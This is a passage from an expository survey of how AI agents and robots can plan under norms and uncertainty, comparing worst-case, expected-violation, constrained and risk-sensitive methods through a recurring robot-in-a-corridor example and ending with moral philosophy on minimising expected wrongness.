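The 2025 work on multi-tier goals by De Giacomo and colleagues offers a way to avoid this gamble. A *multi-tier goal* is a list of increasingly demanding objectives, where any history that satisfies one objective also satisfies all the easier ones. At every point, an *adaptive* plan guarantees the hardest objective that the agent can guarantee. Without giving up that guarantee, it keeps open the hardest further objective that the agent could achieve if the environment cooperated. If the environment's cooperation lets the agent guarantee a harder objective, the plan then guarantees that one too.

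In the corridor, the lower tier could be "the child is never harmed" and the higher tier "the child is never harmed and the medicine arrives without delay". Only Wait guarantees the lower tier, so the robot would choose it. This result depends on the order of the norms. If punctual delivery came first, the robot would choose Fast, the only plan that is always on time.

When an agent makes more than one decision, an adaptive plan can do better than playing safe. The paper describes a robot that must clean Office D, should preferably clean Lab II as well, and should ideally clean the lab first. The lab lies behind gates that the building manager may close at any time. The adaptive plan takes a route that avoids the gates, cleans Office D, and then cleans the lab if the gates are still open. A best-effort plan for the office alone might stop once the office is clean, while one for both rooms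 might start with the lab, where the manager could lock the robot in before it reaches the office. De Giacomo and colleagues prove that an adaptive plan always exists, and that the computation needed to find one grows only with the square of the number of tiers.

Other researchers keep a single goal and count the cost of reaching it. In *Beyond Winning Strategies*, Muvvala, Ho and Lahijanian (2024) study games in which each action has a cost and the total is infinite if the agent never reaches the goal. They call non-dominated plans *admissible*. With costs included, a winning plan may no longer be admissible. In their example, two plans guarantee reaching the goal at a cost of at most 10, but one can cost less if the environment cooperates, so it dominates the other. A third plan may reach the goal at a cost of 1 or never reach it. It is admissible because neither of the others can ever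 cost as little, but it is clearly reckless.

Their general result shows how much recklessness dominance allows. An admissible plan must either have some chance of costing less than the lowest cost the agent can guarantee from the point it has reached, or be certain to cost exactly that much. In the corridor, the best guarantee is Wait's cost of 6. Fast may cost 0 and Slow may cost 2, so both are admissible gambles.

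Muvvala and colleagues propose *admissible winning* plans to rule out reckless gambles. These plans are admissible and never give up a guarantee of reaching the goal once the agent has one. They prove that such a plan always exists. In one test, a robot on a grid has to reach a goal square while avoiding another player. Some admissible plans send the robot west, which gives up its guarantee and relies on the other player keeping away. The admissible winning plan sends it north, which preserves the guarantee, and takes a shortcut if the other player stays in the corner. Best-effort synthesis would treat the shortcut and the longer route as equally good, since both reach the goal.

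A plan that guarantees arrival can still endanger people. All three plans in the corridor eventually deliver the medicine at a finite cost, so all of them, including Fast, would be admissible winning plans. The designer can also set a budget that the worst case must not exceed. A budget of 8 would exclude Fast and leave Slow and Wait, while a budget of 6 would leave only Wait. Setting a budget is less rigid than always minimising the worst case, but somebody has to decide what worst case is tolerable.

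### Worst-case planning with a short look-ahead

Adam and Eiter (2025), in *ASP-Driven Emergency Planning for Norm Violations in Reinforcement Learning*, apply worst-case choice to agents that learned how to behave before anyone imposed a particular norm. Retraining such an agent can take too long if it is already at work. Instead, a separate planner changes its actions when the learned behaviour would break the norm. From time t onwards, the planner looks for

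π* = argmin over π of [ max over h in H(π, t) of Σ p(Φ, s(t′), t′) ], summing over all times t′ > t

Here Φ is the norm, H(π, t) is the set of histories that can still happen if the agent follows plan π, and p is the penalty for violating Φ in state s(t′) at time t′. For each plan, the planner adds up the penalties along every possible history, and it picks the plan whose largest total is smallest. If several plans tie, it picks the one closest to what the agent had learned to prefer. A plan whose largest total is zero guarantees no further violations.

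Solving this exactly is usually impractical. Finding a sequence of actions that works against every possible behaviour of the environment is EXPSPACE-complete, so it can require memory that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. In Adam and Eiter's approach, the agent therefore plans only k steps ahead, carries out the first action or two, and then plans again. On large maps, it also considers only what lies within a radius r of itself. They write the planner in answer set programming, in which the programmer states rules and penalties and a solver searches for the solutions with the lowest penalty. One part of the program proposes a sequence of actions, and another checks it against everything the environment could do.

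The experiments used a different version of the formula, which maximises the plan's expected reward minus its worst total penalty. Adam and Eiter chose it so that the agent would not get stuck when no plan could keep the norm. They set the penalties higher than the rewards, so avoiding violations still came first, but the experiments did not test pure worst-case choice.

One test was Gardener, a board game in which the agent has to reach a target square as quickly as possible and kills any plant or frog it steps on. Frogs move unpredictably. On 100-by-100 grids with 1,000 plants and no frogs, the agent killed 11.2 plants per game without the planner, 6.0 with a look-ahead of one step, and 2.7 with a look-ahead of six steps and a radius of five. With 250 plants and 250 frogs, it killed 4.0 plants and 2.8 frogs without the planner. A six-step look-ahead with a radius of three reduced these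 numbers to about 0.9 and 0.6, but planning took 1.4 seconds per step. Widening the radius to five increased the planning time to 6.5 seconds per step and saved no more plants or frogs.

The researchers also tested two norms in Pac-Man, over 1,000 games for each setting. The "vegan" norm forbids eating any ghost, and the "vegetarian" norm allows only the blue ghost. The table shows the results for the vegan norm on the largest map, which has four ghosts.

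| Agent | Ghosts eaten per game | Games won | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned behaviour only | 2.28 | 81% | 2581 |
| Planner with k = 1, r = 3 | 0.07 | 76% | 2014 |
| Planner with k = 6, r = 5 | 0.03 | 88% | 2212 |

The planner reduced ghosts eaten to at most 0.09 per game in every setting. At the best setting, the agent also won more often, although its average score fell by 369 points. A ghost is worth 200 points, so eating 2.25 fewer ghosts per game would by itself lower the score by 450 points. The drop is therefore mostly due to following the norm rather than to poor play. Under the vegetarian norm, the agent ate at most 0.04 forbidden ghosts per game, down from 1.68, and still ate the blue ghost nearly as often as before.

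A third test involved a network router with limited storage. One norm required it to discard news items after ten time steps, and another required it to keep government items for at least twenty. Violations of the news norm fell by 81% to 95% in five simulated scenarios. Violations of the government norm fell to zero in four of them. In the fifth, they fell only from 95 to 88, because there were so many government items that they filled the storage and no plan could have kept them all.

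These experiments show that a planner can impose a new norm quickly and with moderate drawbacks. They provide less evidence about the value of considering the worst case, because they compare the planner with an agent that had never learned the norm, not with a planner that expects ghosts or frogs to behave typically. In Pac-Man, looking one step ahead already prevented nearly all the violations, and looking further ahead mainly increased wins. Looking further ahead mattered more for compliance with the norm in Gardener, where an agent can walk into a place that it cannot leave without killing something.

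### Does planning for the worst make agents timid?

A common objection to worst-case choice is that it makes agents too cautious to be useful. In the corridor, the robot delivers late every time to avoid a collision that may never happen. Years of evidence that children seldom run at robots would not change this, because worst-case choice doesn't use probabilities. A self-driving car that planned this way might never join a busy road, since any driver could speed up and close the gap.

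This caution gives the child's parents a definite assurance that does not depend on anyone's estimate of how children behave. It also makes sense when the robot faces someone who wants to cause harm and will look for its weaknesses. But neither reason justifies treating an ordinary child as an enemy, and the patient waiting for medicine could reasonably complain about the delay.

Recent work on self-driving cars provides some evidence about the objection. In *adversarial training*, a driving system learns to maximise its reward in simulated traffic, while another program steers the traffic towards collisions to minimise that reward. The training therefore aims at good performance in the worst case. Mei, Nie and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Attacks to Curricula* that this goes wrong when the program creates collisions that no driver could avoid. The system then receives a large penalty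 whatever it does, learns nothing about which action is better, and may become overly conservative. This resembles a fragile domain, where every plan has the same worst case.

In *World Models as Adversaries*, Nie, Mei and colleagues (2026) tested their method without the constraint that keeps the trained system close to a reference system that already drives well in ordinary traffic. Without it, the score on a test of randomly chosen traffic situations fell from 90.71 to 88.60 out of 100, and progress along the route in normal simulated traffic fell slightly. On a test of difficult situations, the score was almost unchanged, at 80.20 compared with 80.05. The system's collision score on the random test also got worse, so excessive caution alone does not explain the small loss there.

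The system still drove somewhat cautiously even with the constraint. In the difficult situations, with other cars behaving normally, it scored 83.60 for progress, compared with 87.93 for the reference system. Its collision score improved from 89.15 to 93.38, and its overall score rose. Fewer collisions may well be worth some lost progress, so slower driving alone does not show that a system is too cautious.

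One reply to the objection is that how timid worst-case choice is depends on the harm assigned to each outcome. If the delay under Wait were rated 9 for harm instead of 6, waiting would have a worse worst case than creeping past, and the robot would choose Slow. Designers need to count the harm done by delay as well as by collisions, or their robots will wait too long.

The robot also doesn't have to commit to one plan for the whole journey. It can wait briefly, see what the child does and plan again. Adam and Eiter's agent replanned after every step or two, and when it looked far enough ahead, it won more games than before. Since its planner also considered reward, this shows only that an agent can give some weight to the worst case and still achieve its goals.

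Designers can also limit which behaviours the planner must prepare for. If the robot could ignore the chance that the child runs, the worst cases would be 4 for Fast, 2 for Slow and 6 for Wait, and it would choose Slow. In the driving research, Nie and colleagues similarly allow at most two hostile cars at a time. Mei and colleagues train the program that creates the scenarios to favour dangerous ones from which an expert driver could still escape. Mei's system needed up to 40.6% fewer training steps than the methods it was compared with, and it had fewer collisions and completed more of its routes in both normal and hostile traffic. The method also matches each scenario's difficulty to the system's current ability, which may explain part of the gain.

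*RiskStage* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026) applies a stricter filter, keeping a scenario only if the car would crash on its recorded path and at least one evasive manoeuvre would prevent the crash. After further training on these scenarios, three driving models had collision rates 8.6% to 12.5% lower on a set of hostile scenarios than models with comparable training on ordinary scenes. The filter tries only certain changes of speed and sideways position, so it may reject some scenarios that a skilled driver could escape.

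The results of filters like these depend on what counts as an escape. If an escape means avoiding harm to the child, every column of the corridor table passes, because Wait always avoids harm. If it means keeping both norms, only the column where the child stays put passes, and a robot that prepared for that column alone would choose Fast.

Filtering also removes cases in which the agent cannot prevent all harm but can still reduce it, so the system gets no practice in doing so. For example, a car that cannot avoid a crash can usually brake and hit more slowly. If the penalty is the same for every crash, training does not reward braking in these scenarios, and they are useless for training. A penalty that increased with the speed of impact would make some of them useful.

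## Minimising expected violation

A robot with evidence about how children usually behave can use it to choose the plan with the lowest *expected violation*, which is the average violation cost of the plan's possible histories, each weighted by its probability:

E(π) = Σ Pr(h | π) · C(h), summing over all histories h

Here Pr(h | π) is the probability of history h if the agent follows plan π, and C(h) is that history's violation cost. For Fast in the corridor, this gives 0.7 × 0 + 0.2 × 4 + 0.1 × 20 = 2.8. As before, Slow has the lowest average, 2.6, so the robot moves slowly past the child.

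This choice depends on how often children run at the robot. Suppose the chance of wandering stays at 0.2 and the chance of running is r, so the child stays put with probability 0.8 − r. The expected violation is then 0.8 + 20r for Fast, 2 + 6r for Slow and 6 for Wait. Fast is best when r is below about 0.086, Slow from there up to two thirds, and Wait above that.

### Computing the average step by step

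Listing every history works in the corridor, where each plan has only three. With three possible outcomes at each of ten steps, a single plan already has 59,049 histories. In a Markov decision process, a planner can avoid listing them by working backwards from the end. Let c(s, a, s′) be the violation cost of moving from state s to state s′ by action a, and let Vₖ(s) be the lowest expected violation the agent can achieve from s with k steps left. Then

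V₀(s) = 0

Vₖ(s) = min over a of Σ P(s, a, s′) · [c(s, a, s′) + Vₖ₋₁(s′)], summing over all next states s′

The planner first finds the best last action in every state, then uses the values of those actions to find the best second-to-last action, and so on. If a norm depends on earlier events, the state has to include information about them, such as whether a deadline has passed.

Suppose the robot can also pause at the entrance to see what the child will do, and the delay counts as a violation of 1. The best plan at the last step then has a violation of 0 if the child stays put, 2 if the child wanders and 6 if the child runs. One step earlier, pausing therefore has an expected violation of 1 + 0.7 × 0 + 0.2 × 2 + 0.1 × 6 = 2. This is lower than the 2.6 for Slow, so the robot should pause.

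The recursion has no separate term for other agents, so their behaviour has to be included in the transition probabilities. If q(b | s) is the chance that the others do b in state s, and T(s, a, b, s′) is the chance of reaching s′ when the agent does a and they do b, then P(s, a, s′) = Σ q(b | s) · T(s, a, b, s′), where the sum is over b. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Makarova and Abbas, 2025) treats other agents as part of the environment in this way. This is reasonable if the others behave the same way whatever plan the agent adopts.

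### Suspending a norm for a price

When norms conflict, every plan may have zero probability of keeping them all, so a planner that maximises this probability has no basis for choosing between plans. *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* (Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2017) avoids this by letting the agent suspend norms. Each norm has a weight w. At every step, the agent chooses an ordinary action and which norms to suspend. Suspending a norm incurs a penalty of w and freezes the automaton that tracks it, so nothing that happens at that step counts as a breach of that norm. The violation cost of a history is Σ γᵗwₜ, where wₜ is the total weight of the norms suspended at step t and γ is a discount factor. The planner uses value iteration to minimise the expected value of this sum.

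The method was tested on a simulated vacuum-cleaning robot in two rooms, with a person who moves between them at random. Keeping the rooms clean had a weight of 1, not interrupting people 5, avoiding damage to the robot 200, and preventing injury to people 40,000. The discount factor was 0.99.

In one scenario, vacuuming a puddle would damage the robot, but the puddle would evaporate in three steps. Waiting had an expected violation of 1 + 0.99 + 0.9801 = 2.9701, compared with 200 for vacuuming, so the robot waited. In another, vacuuming broken glass would damage the robot, but the glass would injure the person if they walked in, which had a 0.125 chance of happening at each step. Leaving the glass for even one step had an expected violation of 1 + 0.125 × 40,000 = 5,001, compared with 200 for vacuuming, so the robot vacuumed it up.

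In the last scenario, the robot could warn the person about the glass, but the person might be on the phone. The robot needed one step to reach them, and the probability that they were still talking by then was 0.8. Interrupting them added 5 × 0.99 × 0.8 = 3.96 to the expected violation, and leaving the room dirty for ever added 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. The total of 103.96 was less than 200, so the robot gave the warning and left the glass on the floor.

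These choices seem sensible, but the last one depends on the discount factor. At 0.995, leaving the room dirty for ever would carry a penalty of 200, and the whole plan about 204. By the same arithmetic, the robot would damage itself to clean up the glass. Kasenberg and Scheutz accept that discounting future wrongs is debatable. They note that a finite horizon also neglects the distant future, and that minimising the long-run average penalty per step would give temporary violations no weight.

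The method also becomes slow as norms accumulate. With ten norms, each ordinary action has 1,024 combinations of norms to keep or suspend, and the number of states also grows exponentially. The four scenarios used at most four norms.

### Learning how many violations to expect

An agent that doesn't know the transition probabilities can learn expected violations from experience. Neufeld trains agents that keep two running estimates for each action in each state, one of future reward and one of future penalties for breaking norms. After each step, the agent moves its penalty estimate for the last action towards the penalty it just received plus the penalties it expects from the next state. With enough experience, the estimates approach the values that the recursion would give, although the agent never works out the probabilities.

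Neufeld combined the two estimates in two ways, by taking a weighted sum and by giving strict priority to avoiding violations. The agent learned the same behaviour with both methods on a very small Pac-Man board with one ghost, which it was not supposed to eat. The table shows averages over 1,000 test games. The filter is a separate program that blocks any action that would immediately break a norm, if a permitted action exists.

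| Agent | Games won | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|
| Reward estimate only | 68.5% | 0.851 |
| Reward and violation estimates | 82.0% | 0.142 |
| Reward estimate only, with filter | 46.6% | 0 |
| Both estimates, with filter | 86.3% | 0.001 |

The violation estimate prevented about five in six violations. The filter removed nearly all the rest, so most of those must have been avoidable at the last moment, and the learned estimates must have been inaccurate in those states. But the filter worked badly by itself because it cannot plan ahead. Neufeld compares it to a car that checks whether it may use a private road only when it reaches the gate, and then has to turn back, when it could have taken another route from the start.

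Strict priority failed in a larger maze, where the agent had to approximate its estimates from a few features of the game. Pac-Man stayed at the starting position, where it could not break the norm. A weighted sum of the two estimates worked much better. The agent won 91.9% of its games and ate 0.034 ghosts per game, compared with 1.67 for an agent that learned only from reward.

*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) suggests a compromise between these two methods. The agent again keeps separate estimates, but it picks the action with the highest expected reward among those whose expected violations are within a tolerance δ of the lowest available. Suppose three actions have expected violations of 0, 0.2 and 1, and expected rewards of 10, 15 and 20. Strict priority selects the first action, while a tolerance of 0.3 selects the second. The tolerance also prevents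 the agent from rejecting a good action because of a tiny error in an estimate. However, small concessions can add up, and an agent that accepts 0.3 extra expected violations at each of ten decisions may commit three more violations on average than it needed to.

Alcaraz also recommends not discounting violations in tasks that are certain to end, so that a distant but unavoidable violation counts in full. This would remove the dependence on the discount factor that affected the vacuum-cleaning robot.

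Other recent work returns to counting immediate violations. *Normative Narrator*, by Neufeld and van Berkel, describes a system that works out which norms each available action would break and lets the agent choose only among the actions that break the fewest. It can also explain the choice by listing the norms each alternative would have broken. They tested it on a simulated taxi that had to take its passenger to a destination but head for safety in a hurricane. Over 100 episodes, the system reduced the average number of violations per episode from about 20 to 14, and the taxi always headed for safety when it had to. But the share of passengers delivered fell from 98% to 55%, partly because the taxi waited at a safe place until time ran out. The norms require some of this loss because they put safety first, but the violation count alone is not enough to tell how much of it a planner that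 looked further ahead could have avoided.

### Maximising reward under a moral constraint

Weights let an agent trade a norm against its task, so a sufficiently valuable task can outweigh the norm. Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein, in *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making*, object to this and keep the two apart. Their planner maximises the expected reward for the task among the plans that satisfy a moral constraint. One version of the constraint limits expected violation. Let J(s) be the expected total penalty for neglected duties from state s onwards under plan π:

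J(s) = Σ P(s, π(s), s′) · [penalties in s′ + J(s′)], summing over all next states s′

A plan is permissible if J, averaged over the possible starting states, is at most a tolerance τ. A stricter version also requires that the plan have no chance of entering certain forbidden states.

For constraints like these, the planner can find the best permissible plan by linear programming, which maximises a weighted sum subject to linear limits. The unknowns are how many times the agent is expected to take each action in each state, with later times discounted. The task reward and the expected penalty are both weighted sums of these numbers, so the moral constraint adds one linear limit.

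Svegliato and colleagues define the *price of morality* as the largest loss of task value, in any state, compared with the best plan that ignores the ethical constraint. In a simulated city, a self-driving car had duties to drive carefully around pedestrians and not to drive needlessly slowly. On one route, the loss fell from 16.1% to 12.0% and then 7.9% as the tolerance rose from 3 to 6 and then 9. Under a constraint based on imitating a model driver who avoided highways and crowded places, the loss was between 30% and 94%, depending on the route.

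They also asked seven planning and robotics experts to make a car follow a set of driving rules, once by changing its rewards and once by defining a constraint. Every car with a constraint met the requirements and drove as efficiently as they allowed. Most of the cars with modified rewards broke the rules too often or were needlessly slow. Defining the constraint took 24 minutes on average, compared with 45 for changing the rewards. The sample was small, but the result supports the complaint that weights are hard to set correctly.

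A constraint can also leave no permissible plan. In the corridor, all three plans have an expected violation of at least 2.6, so a tolerance of 2 for harm and delay together excludes them all. Svegliato and colleagues call such a system unrealisable and advise its developers to reconsider the moral requirements or the model. Until they do, a robot already at the entrance has no plan, as also happens when it searches only for a guarantee. A planner could avoid this problem by finding the lowest achievable expected violation, then maximising reward among the plans that achieve it.

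If the planner may choose at random, a limit on an average can also have the odd effect of making it sometimes choose a more harmful action. Suppose the robot must keep expected harm, not counting delay, at or below 1, and otherwise wants to arrive as early as possible. Slow has an expected harm of 0.6 and Fast has 2.8. The best permissible plan is to choose Fast with probability 2/11 and Slow otherwise, which brings expected harm to exactly 1. The planner uses the tolerance that Slow leaves over for occasional fast runs. Similarly, Svegliato's car, with a tolerance of 9, sometimes drove its first road at high speed when there were few pedestrians.

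Makarova and Abbas use a constraint on probability, such as "with probability at least 0.85, the robot avoids the hazard until it reaches the goal". Their method starts with a plan that satisfies the constraint and goes through the states one at a time. In each state, it finds the actions that keep the probability high enough and switches to the one with the highest expected reward if this improves the plan. It stops when no single switch improves the plan.

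The result always satisfies the constraint, but it may be a *local optimum*, because a better plan might require changing the actions in two states at once. In a model with only six states, the method missed the best plan for the 0.85 requirement. Random switches helped it escape local optima, but even with the best setting it found the best plan in only 42 of 100 runs. Makarova and Abbas could check this because the model was small enough to test every plan, which is impossible for most real problems.

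### When the probabilities are wrong

Kasenberg and Scheutz assume that the agent knows every transition probability, which they acknowledge is rare in practice. Their broken-glass result holds even if the estimated chance of the person walking in is far off, since leaving the glass for one step adds more than 200 to the expected violation as long as that chance is above about 0.005. The corridor result is more sensitive to error, because r is estimated at 0.1 and Fast becomes the best plan below 0.086. To tell these two values apart with reasonable confidence, the hospital would have to observe about 1,800 children.

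Mistakes about r do little harm near the threshold, because the two plans are almost equally good there. Larger mistakes are more serious when the robot underestimates the danger than when it overestimates it. If the robot believes that r is 0.2 when it is really 0.05, it chooses Slow and incurs an expected violation of 2.3, when Fast would have given 1.8. If it believes that r is 0.05 when it is really 0.2, it chooses Fast and incurs 4.8, when Slow would have given 3.2. The underestimate adds 1.6 to the expected violation, about three times the 0.5 added by the overestimate.

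A robot that learns from experience is likely to make this kind of underestimate, because rare events are often missing from small samples. If one child in ten runs at the robot, there is a 12% chance that none of the first 20 will. A robot that learned from those 20 encounters would conclude that children never run, and would almost certainly choose Fast.

More data does not help if the agent cannot represent the relevant difference. In one test in Neufeld's larger maze, Pac-Man was allowed to eat blue ghosts but not orange ones. The agent still avoided both because its features recorded only the number of nearby ghosts, not their colour. After Neufeld added separate features for the two colours, the agent ate an average of 0.813 blue and 0.020 orange ghosts per game.

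One remedy is to use a range of probabilities, as in the uncertainty sets that Suilen and colleagues survey. The planner calculates each plan's expected violation under the least favourable probabilities in the range, then chooses the plan with the lowest result. In the recursion, it takes the maximum over the permitted probabilities before the minimum over actions. If r is between 0.05 and 0.2, the highest expected violations are 4.8 for Fast, 3.2 for Slow and 6 for Wait, so the robot chooses Slow. If r could be anything from 0 to 0.8, they are 16.8, 6.8 and 6, so the robot waits. The wider the range, the closer this method comes to worst-case choice. Somebody still has to justify the range, and the method offers no protection if the true value lies outside it.

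### Combining chance with a hostile opponent

A *stochastic game* includes both uncertainty from chance and uncertainty from people who may want the agent to fail. *Solving Qualitative Multi-Objective Stochastic Games* (Graf, Lin and Majumdar, 2026) studies a version in which each state belongs to the agent, an opponent or chance, and the owner of the current state determines the next one. To find the expected violation against a hostile opponent, the recursion takes the lowest value in the agent's states, the highest in the opponent's states, and the probability-weighted average in chance states.

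Suppose there is a 10% chance that the person in the corridor is a prankster, who sees what the robot is doing and responds in the most damaging way, and a 90% chance that it is a child who behaves as before. Fast then has an expected violation of 0.9 × 2.8 + 0.1 × 20 = 4.52, Slow has 3.14 and Wait has 6. The robot still chooses Slow, and would switch to Wait only if the chance of meeting a prankster rose above about 63%, whereas a robot that assumed everyone was hostile would always wait, even for a child.

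The theory of these games is well developed for agents with a single objective, but games with several objectives are much harder. Graf and colleagues consider objectives that require the agent to reach certain states or never leave them, either with probability one or with a probability above zero. For example, a robot might have to be certain of never harming the child and have some chance of arriving on time.

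If the objectives form a simple list joined by "and", the game is *determined*, meaning that either the agent has a plan that succeeds against every opponent, or the opponent has a single strategy that defeats every plan. In the corridor, a hostile child can defeat every plan by running at the robot. Fast and Slow then harm the child, and Wait makes the robot late. Deciding who wins these games is PSPACE-complete, the same complexity that Grandi and colleagues found for detecting a moral conflict.

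Games that combine the two kinds of probability requirement with "and" and "or" are not always determined. The opponent may be able to counter each of the agent's plans without having a single strategy that defeats them all, so the outcome can depend on whether the opponent knows the agent's plan. Graf and colleagues prove that deciding whether the agent can win is NEXPTIME-hard, and they do not know whether any algorithm can always decide it.

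Limits on averages also cause problems. Graf and colleagues cite work by Chen and colleagues on games with several requirements on expected totals, such as separate limits on expected harm and expected delay. These games are not determined in general, and no algorithm can always tell whether the agent has a winning plan that does not use randomness. Adding harm and delay into one violation cost avoids these problems, which is a practical rather than a moral reason to use a common scale.

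### Averages that hide a catastrophe

A plan that scores a violation of 2.6 every time has the same expected violation as one that scores 26 one time in ten and zero otherwise. If the rare outcome is more than ten times as bad as the certain one, its severity weight should be higher, but higher weights make the average more sensitive to errors in small probabilities. If a catastrophe has a weight of 20,000, an error of 0.001 in its probability changes the average by 20. The average is therefore least reliable for rare disasters, for which data are also scarcest.

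Designers can respond by limiting the probability of harm or by averaging only over the worst cases. The table shows the figures for the corridor, with harm and delay added together in the last three columns.

| Plan | Chance of any harm | Average of all cases | Average of worst 20% | Average of worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.3 | 2.8 | 12 | 20 |
| Slow | 0.1 | 2.6 | 5 | 8 |
| Wait | 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

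A *probability cap* excludes any plan whose chance of harm is above a limit, and the robot then minimises expected violation among the remaining plans. A cap of 0.1 allows Slow and Wait, so the robot chooses Slow. A cap of 0.05 allows only Wait. Makarova and Abbas concede that such caps can seem arbitrary, but point out that engineers often derive them from component failure rates and a broader argument about what is acceptable. The period the cap covers also matters. A robot with a 0.1 chance of harming a child on each trip has about a 65% chance of harming at least one child over ten trips.

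A cap on any harm does not distinguish a bruise from a broken leg. To limit serious harm more tightly, designers would need a separate cap for each grade of injury.

A *tail average*, known in finance as conditional value at risk, does take severity into account. For a fraction α, it is the average cost of the worst α of cases. The worst 20% of cases for Slow consist of the 10% in which the child runs, at a cost of 8, and another 10% at a cost of 2, which gives an average of 5. Formally, the tail average is

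min over t of { t + E[max(C − t, 0)] / α }

where C is the violation cost and t is a trial threshold. For Slow with α = 0.2, the best threshold is 2, and the formula gives 2 + (0.1 × 6)/0.2 = 5.

When α is 1, the tail average equals the ordinary average, and it approaches the worst case as α approaches zero. A smaller α therefore makes the robot more cautious. In the corridor, Wait is best when α is below 15% and Slow is best when α is above 15%. Fast is never best, although its ordinary average is only slightly higher than Slow's.

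Both remedies can make a robot change its mind without learning anything unexpected. Suppose the corridor is empty half the time, in which case every plan has zero violation. Before setting out, a robot that judges plans by the average over their worst 10% of cases decides to use Slow if it meets a child, because Slow has a tail average of 5 and Wait has 6. If it then meets a child, the tail averages become 8 for Slow and 6 for Wait, so it prefers to wait. A cap of 0.05 on the chance of harm causes the same reversal, because the chance under Slow is 0.05 before the robot sets out and 0.1 once it has met a child.

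The designers must therefore decide whether the robot should keep to its original plan or reapply the test at each decision. Reapplying the test makes the robot wait for every child, even though Slow was acceptable for the journey as a whole. Minimising expected violation avoids this problem, because the recursion builds the best plan for the whole journey from the best action at each later point. Slow has the lowest average violation both before the robot sets out and after it meets a child.

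## Whether it is right to minimise expected wrongdoing

A planner that minimises expected violation takes as given how serious each violation is and looks for the plan whose violations are least serious on average. Whether it is right to act this way is a question for moral philosophy. The answer is least clear for wrongs such as killing, which many people think no amount of good can justify.

### What is right on the evidence

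In a well-known case by the philosopher Frank Jackson, a doctor, Jill, is treating John for a minor but not trivial skin complaint. Drug A will very probably relieve it without curing it. Of drugs B and C, one would cure John completely and the other would kill him, and Jill cannot tell which is which. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* explains that in one sense, the *objective* "ought", which depends on all the facts, Jill ought to prescribe whichever drug is the cure. But she cannot act on this "ought", and we would blame her for prescribing B even if B turned out to be the cure. There must also be an *evidence-relative* "ought", which depends on what she has reason to believe, and in this sense she ought to prescribe A.

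An act can be objectively wrong yet permissible on the evidence available at the time, and the reverse is also possible. Lazar's *Duty and Doubt* considers firefighters who burn off dry vegetation to reduce the danger of bushfires. If the wind turns in the afternoon and drives the fire towards a town, starting the burn was objectively wrong. It may still have been permissible on the morning's evidence, unless a reliable forecast had predicted the change.

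Jill knows that A is not the objectively best drug, but prescribing it is still right on her evidence. This rules out the principle that one should do whatever is most likely to be objectively best. If a full cure has a value of 100, a partial cure 90 and death −100, then B and C each have an average value of 0, while A has 90. In the corridor, following this principle would mean choosing Fast, which is the best plan seven times in ten. Slow has the lowest expected violation, although it is best only when the child wanders, which happens two times in ten.

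### The case for minimising expected wrongness

A more promising principle, "minimise expected objective wrongness", is one of those that Lazar (2019), in *Deontological Decision Theory and the Grounds of Subjective Permissibility*, considers. Let Pr(s) be the probability, on the agent's evidence, that the world is in state s. Let W(a, s) be how seriously wrong act a would be in that state, with zero for any permissible act. The expected wrongness of a is then

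EW(a) = Σ Pr(s) · W(a, s), summing over all states s

Written out as an argument, the case for the principle has five premises:

1. What an agent ought to do depends on the evidence and not only on the facts.
2. In each possible state, each act is either permissible or wrong to some degree, and all these degrees lie on one scale.
3. A possible wrong counts in proportion to its probability.
4. Nothing else counts, so an act that is permissible in some state adds zero there, however much good it does.
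5. The agent must choose an act with the lowest total.

The drug case supports premise 1 and shows why premise 2 refers to degrees. Suppose the wrongness of a prescription is the amount by which it falls short of the best one. Drug A is certain to fall short by 10, while B and C each have an even chance of falling short by 200, an expected shortfall of 100. If every wrong counted the same, the expected wrongdoing would be 1 for A and 0.5 for each of B and C, so Jill would have to prescribe B or C and risk John's life.

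The single scale in premise 2 will trouble anyone who doubts that an injured child and a late delivery are comparable. In *Duty and Doubt*, Lazar argues that such doubts lead to paralysis. Suppose we could not compare killing an innocent person with saving the natural beauty of a national park. Then we could not compare a tiny chance of killing someone with saving the park either. If we could, we could raise the chance step by step until the two were about equally important, and that would tell us how the killing itself compares. Since nearly every act carries a tiny chance of killing somebody, we could hardly ever choose rationally. But this argument assumes that the rising chance reaches a point of rough equality. The risk might instead go from being clearly less important than the park to a range where neither outweighs the other. Someone who believes this can still dismiss tiny risks,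 and is unable to choose rationally only when the risk is middling.

The usual defence of premise 3 is that averaging gives the best results in the long run. *Deontologists* cannot use this defence, because they hold that some acts are wrong even when they would have the best results. Lazar offers them a different defence, in which probabilities represent the evidence and degrees of wrongness represent what matters morally. Anyone who has a moral reason to give a possible wrong extra weight should therefore increase its degree of wrongness and leave its probability unchanged.

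Reckless acts challenge this division. If the robot drives at full speed and the child stays where she is, the corridor table shows a cost of zero. A deontologist may reply that the robot wronged the child by endangering her, even though she was unharmed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents this as a reason to doubt any method based on averaging, because the cost of one outcome now depends on how likely the others were. Lazar accepts this dependence and includes it in the degrees of wrongness. In his view, a soldier's killing of an innocent person is objectively worse the more likely it was, when she acted, that the victim was innocent. This preserves the formula, but designers would then need to know the probabilities before they could fill in a table of costs.

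### Weighing verdicts or weighing reasons

Minimising expected wrongness is an example of what Lazar calls the "verdicts" approach. It starts from judgements about whether each act would be permissible in each state, and weights them by probability. The "reasons" approach instead weights the underlying considerations, such as the harm to the child and the lateness of the medicine, and reaches a judgement only at the end.

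Minimising expected violation also minimises expected wrongness if an act's wrongness is its shortfall from the best available act. In the corridor, the lowest possible violation costs in the three columns are 0, 2 and 6, and their probability-weighted average is 1. The expected shortfalls are therefore 1.8 for Fast, 1.6 for Slow and 5 for Wait. Each is 1 less than the plan's expected violation, so the ranking is the same.

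They diverge when an act can be permissible without being the best. Suppose a nurse could spend her day off taking a lonely patient to the sea, but she thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that she promised to cover a colleague's shift that day. Let the reason for the trip have strength 8 and the reason to keep a promise have strength 10. If she promised, the trip is wrong by a margin of 2. If she didn't, the trip is generous but not required, because it is her day off. Staying at home is permissible either way.

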